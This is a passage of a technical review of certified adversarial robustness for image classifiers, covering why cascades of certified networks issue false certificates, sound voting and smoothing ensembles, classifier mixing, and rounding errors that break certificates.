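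On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, reported certified robust accuracy rose from 53.9 per cent for one residual network to 63.6 per cent for a cascade. On MNIST, with an ℓ2 budget of 1.58, it rose from 43.5 to 75.6 per cent. Both headline results in the paper's abstract come from cascades and are given as robust error (100 per cent minus certified robust accuracy). On MNIST, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, robust error was 3.1 per cent, compared with a previous best of 5.8 per cent. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, it was 36.4 per cent, compared with 80 per cent.

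Cascades are also easy to assemble. They use only a label and a certification result from each classifier, so a developer can combine a neural network with a decision tree and use a different certifier for each.

Let F_i(x) be the label that constituent i gives to x, for i from 1 to N. Let c_i(x) be 1 if its certifier returns "robust" at x for budget ε, and 0 otherwise. The cascade returns

F_j(x) with a certificate, where j is the smallest i for which c_i(x) = 1,

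or, if every c_i(x) is 0,

F_N(x) without a certificate.

*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses this definition. In the last line of Wong and colleagues' pseudocode, the cascade instead returns "no certificate" and no label if no constituent has a certificate.

### Two sound certifiers and a false certificate

Mangal and colleagues proved that a cascade can issue a false certificate even when every constituent classifier has a sound certifier. Their counterexample uses two classifiers, A and B, which the cascade applies in that order, and two inputs, x and x′, no more than ε apart.

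| Input | Classifier A | Classifier B | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | "dog", no certificate | "cat", certificate | "cat", certificate |
| x′ | "dog", certificate | "cat", no certificate | "dog", certificate |

Both certificates are correct. A's certificate at x′ covers x, and A labels x "dog", but the cascade doesn't use that label because A has no certificate at x. B's certificate at x covers x′, and B labels x′ "cat", but at x′ the cascade has already returned A's label.

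Suppose the inputs are again points on a line, with ε = 1 and exact checks for both classifiers. A labels every point below 2 "dog" and the rest "cat", while B labels every point above 0 "cat" and the rest "dog". At 1.5, the checks cover the range from 0.5 to 2.5. A's check fails because its boundary at 2 lies inside that range, but B's check passes, so the cascade returns "cat" with a certificate. At 0.8, the range runs from −0.2 to 1.8. A labels all of it "dog", so the cascade returns "dog" with a certificate, although the two inputs are only 0.7 apart.

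Applied to the rest of the line, the rule labels everything below 1 "dog" and everything above 1 "cat". The cascade therefore has a boundary at 1, where neither A nor B has one. Yet it certifies a radius of 1 at every point except 1 itself, including points 0.001 from that boundary.

When a cascade chooses classifier B at an input x, B's certificate guarantees that B gives the same label throughout the ball around x, but not that the cascade will choose B throughout the ball. That choice depends on which certifiers succeed, and certification can succeed at one point in the ball and fail at another even when no classifier changes its label.

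A cascade of two GloRo nets can give different labels to two inputs within ε of each other without abstaining on either, which a single GloRo net never does. Better certifiers would not prevent this, since both checks in the example are already exact. Abstaining when no constituent has a certificate would not prevent it either, because the cascade has a certificate at both inputs.

An attacker can move the input in either direction between the two points. Moving it from 1.5 to 0.8 lets A certify its prediction, so the cascade returns A's label instead of B's. Moving it from 0.8 to 1.5 makes A's check fail, so the cascade returns B's label. The second move is a degradation attack on A, but the user of the cascade gets a different label instead of an abstention.

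### How the attack searches for counterexamples

To find out how often such points occur in trained networks, Mangal and colleagues built a search that they call the cascade attack. It takes an input x and works as follows:

1. Record the label y that the cascade gives to x.
2. List every constituent that gives x a label other than y, and add the last constituent whatever its label.
3. For each constituent on the list, search the ε-ball around x for a point at which it has a certificate and no earlier constituent does. For the last constituent, search for a point at which its label differs from y and no earlier constituent has a certificate.
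4. Run the whole cascade at the point found, and stop if the cascade returns a label other than y.

The second step saves work because a constituent that labels x as y cannot overturn the answer by certifying a different label at a point within ε of x. That certificate would also cover x, so the constituent would have to give x the different label. The last constituent stays on the list because the cascade uses its answer even without a certificate.

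The search follows gradients for 100 steps. Running the certifier at every step would take a lot of computation, so the attack normally uses substitutes for it. To obtain a certificate for the target constituent, it raises that constituent's score for its own label. To make the earlier constituents fail certification, it pushes each one's label scores towards equality, which shrinks its margin. Because the search uses gradients, the attacker needs the networks' weights, although the cascade uses only their outputs.

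On one MNIST cascade of small networks at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the substitutes cut the time for 32 images from 4.34 to 0.06 minutes. They also missed some counterexamples, so the cascade's empirical robust accuracy was 7.67 per cent with the substitutes, compared with 4.93 per cent with the certifier itself in the search.

### What the attack found

The test used cascades released by Wong and colleagues, with two to seven constituents each. In the table, "small" convolutional networks have two convolutional layers and "large" ones have four. Networks marked "exact" were trained on exact bounds, and the others on random estimates of those bounds. The counterexample column gives the share of images correctly labelled and certified by the cascade for which the attack found an input within ε that the cascade labels differently.

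| Data and network | Budget ε | Best constituent, certified accuracy | Cascade, claimed certified accuracy | Counterexamples found | Cascade, empirical robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, exact | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 95.54% | 96.33% | 88.71% | 11.17% |
| MNIST, small | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 94.94% | 96.07% | 81.93% | 17.51% |
| MNIST, large | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 95.55% | 96.27% | 86.37% | 13.27% |
| MNIST, small | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 56.21% | 65.41% | 88.87% | 7.67% |
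| MNIST, large | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 58.02% | 65.50% | 85.27% | 9.65% |
| CIFAR-10, small | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 46.43% | 56.65% | 11.51% | 50.13% |
| CIFAR-10, large | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 52.65% | 64.87% | 10.47% | 58.15% |
| CIFAR-10, small | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 20.58% | 28.32% | 16.00% | 23.79% |
| CIFAR-10, large | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 16.04% | 20.83% | 17.67% | 17.15% |
| MNIST, small, exact | ℓ2, 1.58 | 43.52% | 75.58% | 44.72% | 43.46% |
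| MNIST, small | ℓ2, 1.58 | 43.34% | 74.66% | 40.93% | 45.73% |
| MNIST, large | ℓ2, 1.58 | 43.96% | 74.50% | 51.95% | 35.81% |
| CIFAR-10, small | ℓ2, 36/255 | 46.05% | 49.89% | 3.61% | 49.27% |
| CIFAR-10, large | ℓ2, 36/255 | 50.26% | 58.72% | 2.70% | 57.17% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | ℓ2, 36/255 | 51.65% | 58.65% | 3.41% | 56.68% |

In every row the cascade's claimed certified accuracy, supposedly a lower bound on its true robust accuracy, exceeds its empirical accuracy, which is an upper bound. In the first row it does so by 85 percentage points. (The paper's abstract gives the claimed accuracy in that row as 97 per cent, but the detailed results give 96.33.)

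In the first row, about 99 in every 100 counterexamples begin with a degradation attack on the first constituent. This constituent is the best in the cascade, and the cascade returns its answer whenever that answer is certified. Its correct certified answers cover 95.54 per cent of the test images, and later constituents add only 0.79 points, for a total of 96.33 per cent. The attack succeeded on 88.71 per cent of these images, or about 85.5 per cent of the test set. At least 84.7 per cent of the test set must therefore be images that the first constituent had correctly certified and on which the attack succeeded. Since the first constituent's certifier is sound, the attack cannot have changed its label on these images. The attack made its certification fail, and a later constituent then gave the wrong label.

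The same arithmetic shows the damage a degradation attack can do to a single network. If an operator ran this first constituent alone and had it abstain whenever it lacked a certificate, the attacker could force it to reject at least 84.7 per cent of the test images, leaving at most 10.9 per cent with a correct certified answer. The corresponding loss for LipNeXt was at most 13.1 points. Mangal's word "drastically" fits this older network. If the operator let it answer without checking for a certificate, at least 95.54 per cent of its answers would stay correct under the same attack.

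The training procedure probably explains why the later constituents did so badly on these images. Wong and colleagues trained each later network only on the examples that the earlier ones had not certified, so the later networks in this cascade learned from a small and unusual set. An attacker can still force the cascade to use them on ordinary digits. Mangal and colleagues observed almost no overlap between the inputs on which the different constituents perform well. But the size of the remaining training set cannot be the whole explanation. In the MNIST cascades at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the best constituent correctly certifies fewer than 60 per cent of the images, yet the attack succeeded about as often there.

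For the images in the counterexample column, the cascade predicted the right label before the attack, but its certificate was false. The consequence for the user depends on which constituent gives the wrong label after the attack. If that constituent certifies its answer, a run-time check accepts the wrong label. If the last constituent answers by default, the wrong label has no certificate, and an operator who abstains in such cases gets no answer instead of a wrong one. Mangal and colleagues do not report how many counterexamples fall into each group, so their empirical accuracies apply to a cascade that always answers.

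The attack did not test the cascade behind the 36.4 per cent headline figure, because the released residual cascades for CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm contain only one network. The released models also differ a little from those in the 2018 paper. For most cascades the two papers' certified accuracies agree within one percentage point, but for three they differ by roughly four to seven. The headline figures are unproven whether or not an attack succeeds, because they rest on the same faulty rule. The best single networks in the 2018 paper had robust errors of 3.7 per cent on MNIST and 46.1 per cent on CIFAR-10. These figures do not depend on the cascade rule and are still clear improvements on the previous 5.8 and 80 per cent.

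### Whether the cascade is worse than its best constituent

In Mangal and colleagues' experiments, the cascade's empirical robust accuracy is lower than the certified accuracy of its best constituent in 7 of the 15 rows of results, all of them on MNIST. The difference is between 8 and 84 points in six of those rows, and 0.06 points, or six test images, in the row for the small exact network in the ℓ2 norm. Mangal and colleagues write in their summary that the cascade's figure is "almost always lower", which these results do not support. Elsewhere they write "often", which is accurate.

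In those seven rows the comparison settles the matter: the constituent alone is more robust than the cascade that contains it.

On CIFAR-10, the cascade's empirical accuracy exceeds the constituent's certified accuracy in all seven rows, by 1.1 to 6.9 points. This does not show that the cascade is better, because it compares an upper bound on the cascade's robust accuracy with a lower bound on the constituent's. For the large network at 2/255, the constituent's true robust accuracy is between 52.65 per cent, which its certifier guarantees, and 67.70 per cent, its ordinary accuracy. The cascade's is at most 58.15 per cent, so either could be higher.

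A stronger attack might lower the cascade's figure by finding more counterexamples, as the search with the real certifier did on MNIST. A tighter certifier might raise the constituent's figure by certifying more of its correct answers, since the convex relaxation is incomplete. Attacking the constituent with a comparable search would at least allow a comparison of two upper bounds, but the paper does not report empirical accuracy for single networks.

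Even if the CIFAR-10 cascades were more robust than their constituents, their certificates would still be unreliable. For the large network at 2/255, about one in ten correct, certified answers had a known counterexample within ε. The attack found no counterexamples for the rest, but that does not prove their certificates true.

### The loss of ordinary accuracy

In 13 of the 15 comparisons, the cascade is also less accurate than its best constituent when nobody attacks them. The two exceptions are the CIFAR-10 cascades at 8/255, where accuracy rises by less than two percentage points. For the small MNIST networks at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, accuracy without an attack falls from 85.23 per cent to 65.80 per cent.

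The cascade can lose accuracy because it discards a constituent's uncertified answers, even when they are correct, and uses the later constituents instead. In the MNIST example, the first constituent classifies 56.21 per cent of the test images correctly with a certificate and another 29.02 per cent correctly without one. The cascade keeps the certified answers but classifies only another 9.59 per cent of the test images correctly.

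Wong and colleagues reported this loss in 2018. They expected it, because a cascade is designed to make the robust error match the ordinary error, and in several of their cascades the two are identical. The guarantees do not hold, so an operator who chose the cascade over its first constituent gave up 19 points of ordinary accuracy and, under attack, nearly 49 points or more of robust accuracy, without gaining the stronger guarantees that seemed at the time to justify the loss.

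Training in sequence causes most of the drop. Mangal and colleagues also trained three networks on the full training set, so they differed only in their random initialisation and the randomness of training. A cascade of these three had an ordinary accuracy of 84.77 per cent at the same budget, close to the 85.23 per cent of the best single network. Its claimed certified accuracy was 66.09 per cent, compared with 56.21 per cent for that network. The extra ten points are also unproven, because the cascade chooses among its constituents by the same rule. Mangal and colleagues report no attack on these cascades.

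### Why a theorem about cascades survives

Blum, Montasser and colleagues (2022) studied cascades theoretically in *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*. They asked whether a training method whose classifiers are accurate but robust on only, say, 10 per cent of inputs could be used to build a system that is robust on 90 per cent. Their system is a cascade in which each classifier answers only if it gives the same label to every point in the ε-ball around the input it receives, and otherwise passes the input on.

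Mangal and colleagues list this design, along with that of Wong and colleagues, as an example of unsound certification. The criticism would be right if a user treated each answer of the cascade as a certificate for the cascade. But the theorem of Blum and colleagues bounds the cascade's robust error, which here means the share of clean inputs for which some permitted change produces a wrong answer or no answer. The theorem does not imply that each answer is such a certificate, and its proof does not rely on that.

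The proof relies on two facts about a constituent with such a check. Suppose the clean input is x and the attacker submits x′, at most ε away. If the constituent answers at x′, it gives the same label as at x, because the ball it checked around x′ contains x. If the constituent is robust at x for 2ε, it answers at every such x′, by the same rule that protects a single classifier against forced rejection.

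If any constituent is robust at x for 2ε, the attacker cannot make the first such constituent pass the input on, so the answer must come from it or from an earlier one. Whichever constituent answers gives the label it would have given to x. The attack can therefore succeed only if one of these constituents mislabels x or no constituent is robust at x for 2ε.

Let T be the number of constituents. Each one trains on the inputs where the attacker can force all earlier ones to abstain. Suppose that on those remaining inputs it is robust for 2ε on at least a share β, and mislabels at most a share e. After t constituents, at most (1 − β)^t of all inputs are left without one that is robust for 2ε. Constituent t can cause errors only on the inputs still left when its turn comes, so it contributes at most e(1 − β)^(t−1). Adding up all the contributions gives

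robust error ≤ e/β + (1 − β)^T.

With β = 0.1, about 30 constituents bring the robust error below 10 per cent if each mislabels at most 0.5 per cent of the inputs that reach it. The theorem also assumes that a classifier exists that is correct and robust at ε on every input.

The cat and dog counterexample is consistent with this bound. At x, classifier A outputs "dog" and classifier B outputs "cat", so at least one of them mislabels a clean input, and the term e/β already accounts for such inputs. The theorem's guarantee is over the distribution of inputs, so it allows false certificates at individual inputs as long as clean mistakes are rare.

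The theorem would guarantee little for the cascades that the attack broke. The first large network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 mislabels 32 per cent of the test images. If it were robust at twice the budget on half of the test images, the first term of the bound alone would be about 0.65.

The two designs also differ in what they remove from the training data. Wong and colleagues drop an example once a constituent can certify it at ε. Blum and colleagues drop it only once some constituent is robust at 2ε on that example, which prevents an attacker from passing the input further down the cascade. Their later constituents therefore learn from the inputs that an attacker could send them.

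They also prove that robustness at ε alone is not enough. They construct a learning problem in which a method produces classifiers that make no ordinary errors and are robust at ε on half of the inputs, yet no method can guarantee a robust error below one half. If each classifier is robust at ε on more than half of the inputs, earlier boosting methods work without the larger radius.

The flaw in the cascade's certificates therefore gave Blum and colleagues no reason to withdraw their theorem. One of them, Montasser, made the work a chapter of his dissertation, *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), and included a section on simple experiments.

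Their proof also suggests a condition for truly certifying a cascade at x. Some constituent must keep its certificate at every input within ε of x, and that constituent and all those before it must give x the same label. Every answer the cascade returns within that distance is then the same. This condition excludes every input at which a later constituent corrects an earlier one's mistake, though such corrections are much of the reason for building a cascade. Voting among the constituents is another sound way to combine them.

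## Combining certified classifiers without losing the guarantee

A vote among certified classifiers can keep the guarantee that a cascade loses, provided the voting rule treats any classifier without a certificate as one that might change its vote. Mangal and colleagues proposed such a rule in the same paper that attacked the cascades. Like a cascade, the rule needs only each classifier's label and certification result.

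### The voting rule and its proof

Each constituent has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For an input x and a budget ε, let C(y) be the total weight of the constituents that give label y with a certificate. Let U be the total weight of those without a certificate, whatever label they give. The ensemble returns the label ŷ with the greatest total weight, counting certified and uncertified votes alike. It issues a certificate only if

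C(ŷ) > U + C(j) for every other label j.

To prove the rule sound, take any x′ within ε of x. The constituents counted in C(ŷ) are locally robust at x, so they still vote for ŷ at x′. Those certified for other labels also keep their votes. Only the uncertified constituents can change theirs. In the worst case, they all vote for the same other label j, which then has at most U + C(j) votes. This is less than C(ŷ), so ŷ still wins at x′.

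The proof uses certificates only at x. At x′, the ensemble's label depends only on the constituents' labels. A cascade's label also depends on which certifiers succeed there. If the "dog" and "cat" classifiers on the line have equal votes, the rule certifies only points at or below −1 and at or above 3, where both classifiers certify the same label. The cascade certified every point except one.

An attacker can still try to force an abstention by making constituent classifiers lose their certificates, but the 2ε rule for single classifiers also applies to the vote. With exact checks, if the vote passes at x for a budget of 2ε, it passes for ε at every x′ within ε of x. Constituents that are robust at x for 2ε keep their label and their certificate for ε at x′, and the vote at x already counted the others as defectors.

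If the constituents are smoothed classifiers, the failure probabilities of their certificates add up. An ensemble certificate built from three certificates that each fail with probability at most 0.1 per cent fails with probability at most 0.3 per cent.

### What three equal votes can achieve

Mangal and colleagues show by example that voting can raise certified robust accuracy. Suppose each of three classifiers is correct and certified on 50 of 100 inputs: the first on inputs 1 to 50, the second on 26 to 75, and the third on 1 to 25 and 51 to 75. Each of the first 75 inputs then gets two correct certified votes out of three, so the ensemble certifies them all and has a certified robust accuracy of 75 per cent.

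No other arrangement of these three classifiers can do better. A correct certified answer needs at least two correct certified votes. If there is only one, at least one of the other two votes counts fully against it, either as an uncertified vote or as a certified vote for a rival class. The three classifiers have 150 correct certified votes in total, which is enough for at most 75 inputs.

Other arrangements do worse. If the three classifiers are identical, the ensemble correctly certifies 50 per cent of inputs. If all three correctly certify the same 25 of the 100 inputs and each alone correctly certifies another 25, every input is correctly certified by at least one classifier, but the ensemble correctly certifies only the shared 25.

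### Voting among trained networks

Mangal and colleagues tried voting among the networks that Wong and colleagues had trained in sequence, and among sets of three networks trained on the full data. They tested both equal votes and weights learned from data. The table gives certified robust accuracy for some of the 23 ensembles.

| Training, data and network | Budget ε | Best constituent | Equal votes | Learned weights |
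|---|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence, MNIST, small, exact | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 95.54% | 0.01% | 95.54% |
| In sequence, MNIST, large | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 58.02% | 26.95% | 58.02% |
| In sequence, CIFAR-10, large | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 52.65% | 18.07% | 52.65% |
| In sequence, CIFAR-10, small | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 20.58% | 10.78% | 19.00% |
| Full data, MNIST, small, exact | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 95.61% | 95.56% | 95.54% |
| Full data, CIFAR-10, small | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 46.43% | 43.48% | 42.35% |
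| Full data, CIFAR-10, small | ℓ2, 36/255 | 46.05% | 37.07% | 42.12% |

Voting did not beat the best constituent in any of the 23 cases. Networks trained in sequence do badly with equal votes because they rarely certify the same inputs. In the first row, all six constituents certify the same test image in only one case out of 10,000.

The learned weights avoid this collapse, but they effectively eliminate voting. In every ensemble, one constituent received more than half of the total weight, so its label always wins and the ensemble has a certificate exactly when that constituent has one. The other networks only add running time. In four of the 23 ensembles, the dominant constituent was not the best one, which lowered the result by up to 4.1 percentage points, although Mangal and colleagues write that learning the weights ensures a result no worse than the best constituent.

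For the networks trained on the full data, Mangal and colleagues blame too much overlap and "almost no diversity". That explanation fits the digits at ε = 0.1, but not the last row. There, a cascade of the three networks gave a correct answer with a constituent's certificate on 52.33 per cent of the images, while at least two constituents did so on only 37.07 per cent. So at least 15 images in every 100 had exactly one correct certificate, which an equal vote cannot use. These networks do differ, but a vote gains only if their correct certificates overlap in pairs, as in the 75 per cent example. Mangal and colleagues left the design of training that would produce this pattern to future work.

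### Averaging the outputs and certifying the result

The voting rule is pessimistic because it counts a constituent that barely misses its certificate as a full vote against the prediction. A developer who can read the constituents' scores can instead average them and certify the average as a single model. Certifying the average with interval bound propagation requires the weights of every network, while randomized smoothing only requires running the networks on many noisy copies of each input.

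Smoothing an ensemble as a whole is sound because the theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any base classifier. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) call this "ensemble before smoothing" in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*. Besides averaging, they tested a rule that returns the label of whichever model has the largest margin. This rule switches between models, as a cascade does, but smoothing applies it to every noisy copy of the input, so the certificate covers the switching.

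They also worked out when an averaged ensemble is robust. Let M be the average margin of the correct label over a rival at x, and G the length of the average of the constituents' margin gradients. If the slopes of the scores change by at most β per unit of distance, the ensemble is robust within radius r if, for every rival,

M ≥ r·G + β·r².

Large margins raise the left side. Gradients that point in different directions partly cancel in the average, which lowers G. With such gradients, an attacker has no single direction that hurts all constituents. Yang and colleagues therefore added two terms to the training loss, one that rewards diverse gradients and one that rewards large margins. Their results below give certified robust accuracy for three networks on CIFAR-10 at several ℓ2 radii.

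| Model | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, trained on noisy images | 47.4% | 23.1% | 13.6% | 7.3% |
| Average of three | 53.6% | 29.2% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Average of three, diversity training | 57.9% | 34.2% | 24.9% | 16.4% |
| One network, adversarial training | 54.4% | 34.8% | 21.9% | 15.7% |
| Average of three | 57.8% | 36.2% | 24.2% | 16.0% |
| Average of three, diversity training | 60.2% | 39.5% | 30.3% | 20.3% |

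Yang and colleagues call the gain from plain averaging negligible, usually less than 2 per cent. Most of their figures support this, but the gain reached about six points for networks trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet, diversity training with adversarially trained constituents raised certified accuracy at radius 3 from 22.0 to 23.2 per cent but lowered accuracy without an attack from 55.2 to 49.8 per cent.

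Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, are more positive about plain averaging, and explain why it works even for networks that differ only in their random start. Noise makes each network's margin fluctuate from copy to copy. If the fluctuations of any two networks have correlation ζ, averaging k of them multiplies the variance by

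(1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k.

With ζ = 0.5, an ensemble of ten networks has 55 per cent of a single network's variance, and adding more networks cannot cut it below 50 per cent. If the average margin favours the right label, lower variance means that more of the noisy copies receive that label, so p_A and the radius rise. An ensemble of ten networks trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images had an average certified radius of 0.648, compared with 0.535 for a single network. With stronger training methods, the gains were smaller, for example from 0.708 to 0.756.

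Certifying one input with ten networks and 100,000 noisy copies takes a million network runs. Horváth and colleagues reduce this number in two ways. First, if the operator fixes the radius in advance, the certifier can start with 100 copies and move on to 1,000, 10,000 and then 120,000 only if the outcome is still unclear. It divides the permitted failure probability among these stages. Second, if the first five networks agree on a noisy copy, the ensemble skips the other five. Together, these changes made certification 67 times faster at radius 0.25 and 12 times faster at radius 1.5, so the ensemble can take less time than one network under the standard procedure.

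The earlier *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* (2020) also learns weights for the constituents. Horváth and colleagues argue that it belongs to a different setting because it does not retain strong certificates for individual inputs. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) instead derives the weights from theory and combines networks trained with different methods.

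### Certified ensembles since 2025

In *CEAR*, Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) smooth an ensemble of five networks and compare two ways of combining them. One takes the geometric median of the five probability vectors, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few extreme outputs cannot move this point far. The other is an average weighted toward networks with higher certified accuracy. In the full method, each network also trains with a different noise level.

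On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, the median without varied noise reached 51 per cent, compared with 46 for the 2020 ensemble and 38 for one network, each at its best noise level. At radius 1.0 the figures were 25, 20 and 15 per cent. Processing 10,000 images took 162 to 171 seconds, depending on the rule, compared with 33 for one network. Those times are too short to include 100,000 noisy copies per image, but they are about five times as long as for one network, as expected with five networks.

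It remains open whether this improves on diversity training, which Sadig and colleagues did not test. Yang and colleagues report higher figures, but they also measured 54.4 per cent for the 2020 ensemble at radius 0.5, so their results are not directly comparable with those of Sadig and colleagues.

The median did better at small radii, and the weighted average often did at large ones. An operator who wanted to choose between them for each input would have to make the choice part of the function being smoothed. Choosing afterwards, based on which ensemble has a certificate, would recreate the cascade.

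Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, give a distributional guarantee instead. Their majority vote runs over random variations of a network's weights as well as over noisy inputs. For two-label problems, they prove that the expected error under any perturbation within a certified radius is at most the training error plus a term that depends partly on the largest singular value of each weight matrix. The bound holds with high probability over the draw of the training data, but it does not identify the inputs on which the vote is right.

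Some ensembles are certified against an attacker who falsifies training labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) concerns ensembles whose members each learn from a separate part of the training data, so that one falsified label can affect only one vote. Its certificates use knowledge of the networks' internals to bound the effect of falsified labels, but they do not cover changes to the input.

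### Mixing an accurate classifier with a robust one

A developer may have one classifier with good certificates and another that is more accurate but has none. *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023) combines their probabilities. With g for the accurate classifier and h for the robust one, the mixture gives label i the score

(1 − α)·g_i(x) + α·h_i(x).

Suppose the mixture gives weight α to h and 1 − α to g, and the leading label of h stays ahead of every other label by at least (1 − α)/α throughout radius r. Then h contributes a lead of at least α · (1 − α)/α = 1 − α to the mixture. Because g's probabilities lie between 0 and 1, g can reduce that lead by at most 1 − α, so the leading label of h stays in front. The argument works only if α is at least one half, because no margin between probabilities can exceed 1. It would fail for raw scores, because the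 differences between g's scores would have no limit.

The certificate requires a certified margin from h but nothing from g, which could be any classifier at all. It costs some radius. If each probability of h is L-Lipschitz, the margin m at x shrinks by at most 2L per unit of distance, and the certified radius of the mixture is

(m − (1 − α)/α) / (2L).

With m = 0.75, L = 1 and α = 0.8, it is 0.25, compared with 0.375 for h alone.

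Wherever the mixture has a certificate, it gives the same label as h. The accurate classifier g can correct h only on inputs without a certificate, so adding it to a fixed h cannot raise certified robust accuracy. It helps indirectly, by making up for the accuracy lost when h is smoothed with more noise. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) uses g this way and, by adjusting α and σ together, reaches much larger certified radii than a smoothed classifier alone with the same accuracy on unattacked inputs. *MixedNUTS* (2024) also mixes probabilities and keeps α at one half or above.

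### Certifying a defence of several steps

*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) certifies systems that adapt to the input over several steps, provided each step receives the input only with Gaussian noise added. For example, the first step might locate the object in one noisy copy, and the second might use that location to process another noisy copy. A final classifier then combines the outputs of all the steps.

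The proof borrows from differential privacy, a theory of how much a noisy output reveals about the data behind it. Here it measures how well anyone could tell, from the outputs, whether the input was x or an altered version at distance r. For one step with noise σ₁, the two possibilities are r/σ₁ standard deviations apart. Over k steps the separations combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, even if later steps depend on earlier outputs:

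r · √(1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_k²).

The system therefore has the same certified radius as ordinary smoothing with a single σ, where 1/σ² is the sum of all the 1/σᵢ². Adapting does not itself reduce the radius, but each added step lowers the combined σ unless the other steps use more noise. Two steps with σ = 0.5 each are equivalent to one step with σ = 0.35, which reduces the radius at p_A = 0.9 from 0.64 to 0.45. To match one step at σ = 0.5, each of the two needs σ = 0.71, so each works from a noisier image. The developer also has to build the system around these noisy steps and cannot simply add the method to an existing cascade whose certifiers examine the clean input.

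*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies the same accounting to a denoiser that rebuilds the image from pure noise, guided towards the input at successive steps. The guidance can be stronger at some steps than at others, as long as the total stays below a limit fixed in advance.

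## Certificates broken by rounding errors

The proofs behind all these methods treat pixel values, weights and scores as real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round the result of nearly every operation to the nearest one. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits and the 64-bit format about sixteen. Rounding can make a single classifier's certificate false even when the proof behind it is correct, whereas a cascade issues false certificates because of the way it combines classifiers.

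Rounding errors can enter in three places. The certifier may round the radius up, and the software that measures the distance between two inputs may round it down. The network also rounds when it classifies the altered input, so its decision boundary differs slightly from the one used in the proof.

### A linear example with three digits

A linear classifier returns "positive" if w·x + b is above zero and "negative" if it is below. Its exact certified radius in the ℓ2 norm is the distance from x to the boundary,

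R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

For a linear classifier with w = (1, 1) and b = 0, the exact radius at x = (1, 1) is 2/√2, or about 1.4142. A computer that keeps three significant digits rounds √2 to 1.41, divides 2 by that to get 1.4184, and rounds the result to 1.42. The certified radius is then too large by about 0.006.

An attacker who subtracts 0.995 from the first coordinate and 1.01 from the second gets (0.005, −0.01). Their sum is −0.005, so the label is "negative". The exact length of the change is 1.4178, which is more than the true radius but less than the certified one, so the certificate is false.

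If the attacker subtracts 1 and 1.01 instead, the label also changes. The exact length is then 1.4213, just outside the certified radius, but the computer rounds it to 1.42 and counts the point as inside.

### A search at the edge of the radius

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for both kinds of point. In their weak threat model, an attack succeeds if the computed length of the change is no greater than the computed radius, as with the second point above. In their strong model, it succeeds only if a guaranteed upper bound on the true length is within the radius, as with the first point above. In both models, the attacker knows the classifier and can query the certifier.

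For a linear classifier, the shortest path to the decision boundary is along the weight vector w. The attack moves the input in that direction by exactly the certified radius, then tries thousands of nearby points, shifting each coordinate of the perturbation by at most two floating-point numbers. ReLU networks are linear only within small regions, so the attack recomputes the direction as the input moves. The table shows the share of inputs for which the attack succeeded, which should be zero if the certificates are sound.

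| Classifier and certifier | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers, exact formula | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear SVMs on pairs of MNIST digits, exact formula | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| Network with one hidden unit, β-CROWN | 2.6% | not tested |
| Network with 100 hidden units, mixed-integer solver | 15.83% | not tested |
| The same design, positive hidden weights only | 60.76% | not tested |

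β-CROWN is a verifier based on bound propagation, while the mixed-integer solver treats certification as an exact optimisation problem. The attack's success rate on random classifiers levels off near one half because rounding is about as likely to lower a certified radius as to raise it, and the attack can succeed only when the radius is raised. The 45 support vector machines (SVMs) are linear classifiers trained for a wide margin, one for each pair of digits. The attack worked on at least one image for 44 of them under the weak threat model and for 11 under the strong one.

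The rates for neural networks measure errors at radii chosen to suit each attack, not at a fixed budget. Jin and colleagues first found an altered image across the decision boundary, then tried to certify the original with the verifier at exactly the distance between the two images. The 15.83 per cent is the share of attacked images for which the verifier issued a false certificate at that distance.

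The exploited errors were mostly tiny. For one SVM image, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the altered image was at a computed distance of 333.6087764918924. On random linear classifiers, the errors were around 10⁻¹⁵. The paper also gives an error as large as 10³, but for a constructed classifier with input values of 3.3 billion and weights of 3.3 billionths. The linear formula gives a radius above 10¹⁶ for this classifier, so the error is less than a trillionth of the radius. Because errors can still be this large in absolute terms, subtracting a fixed amount such as 0.1 from every radius does not reliably fix the problem.

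### Why conservative certifiers are less exposed

At a fixed ε, rounding errors can make a certificate false only if they exceed the amount by which the certifier underestimates the classifier's robustness plus any margin by which the input passed the check. An exact certifier does not underestimate robustness, so an attacker only has to find an input that barely passes.

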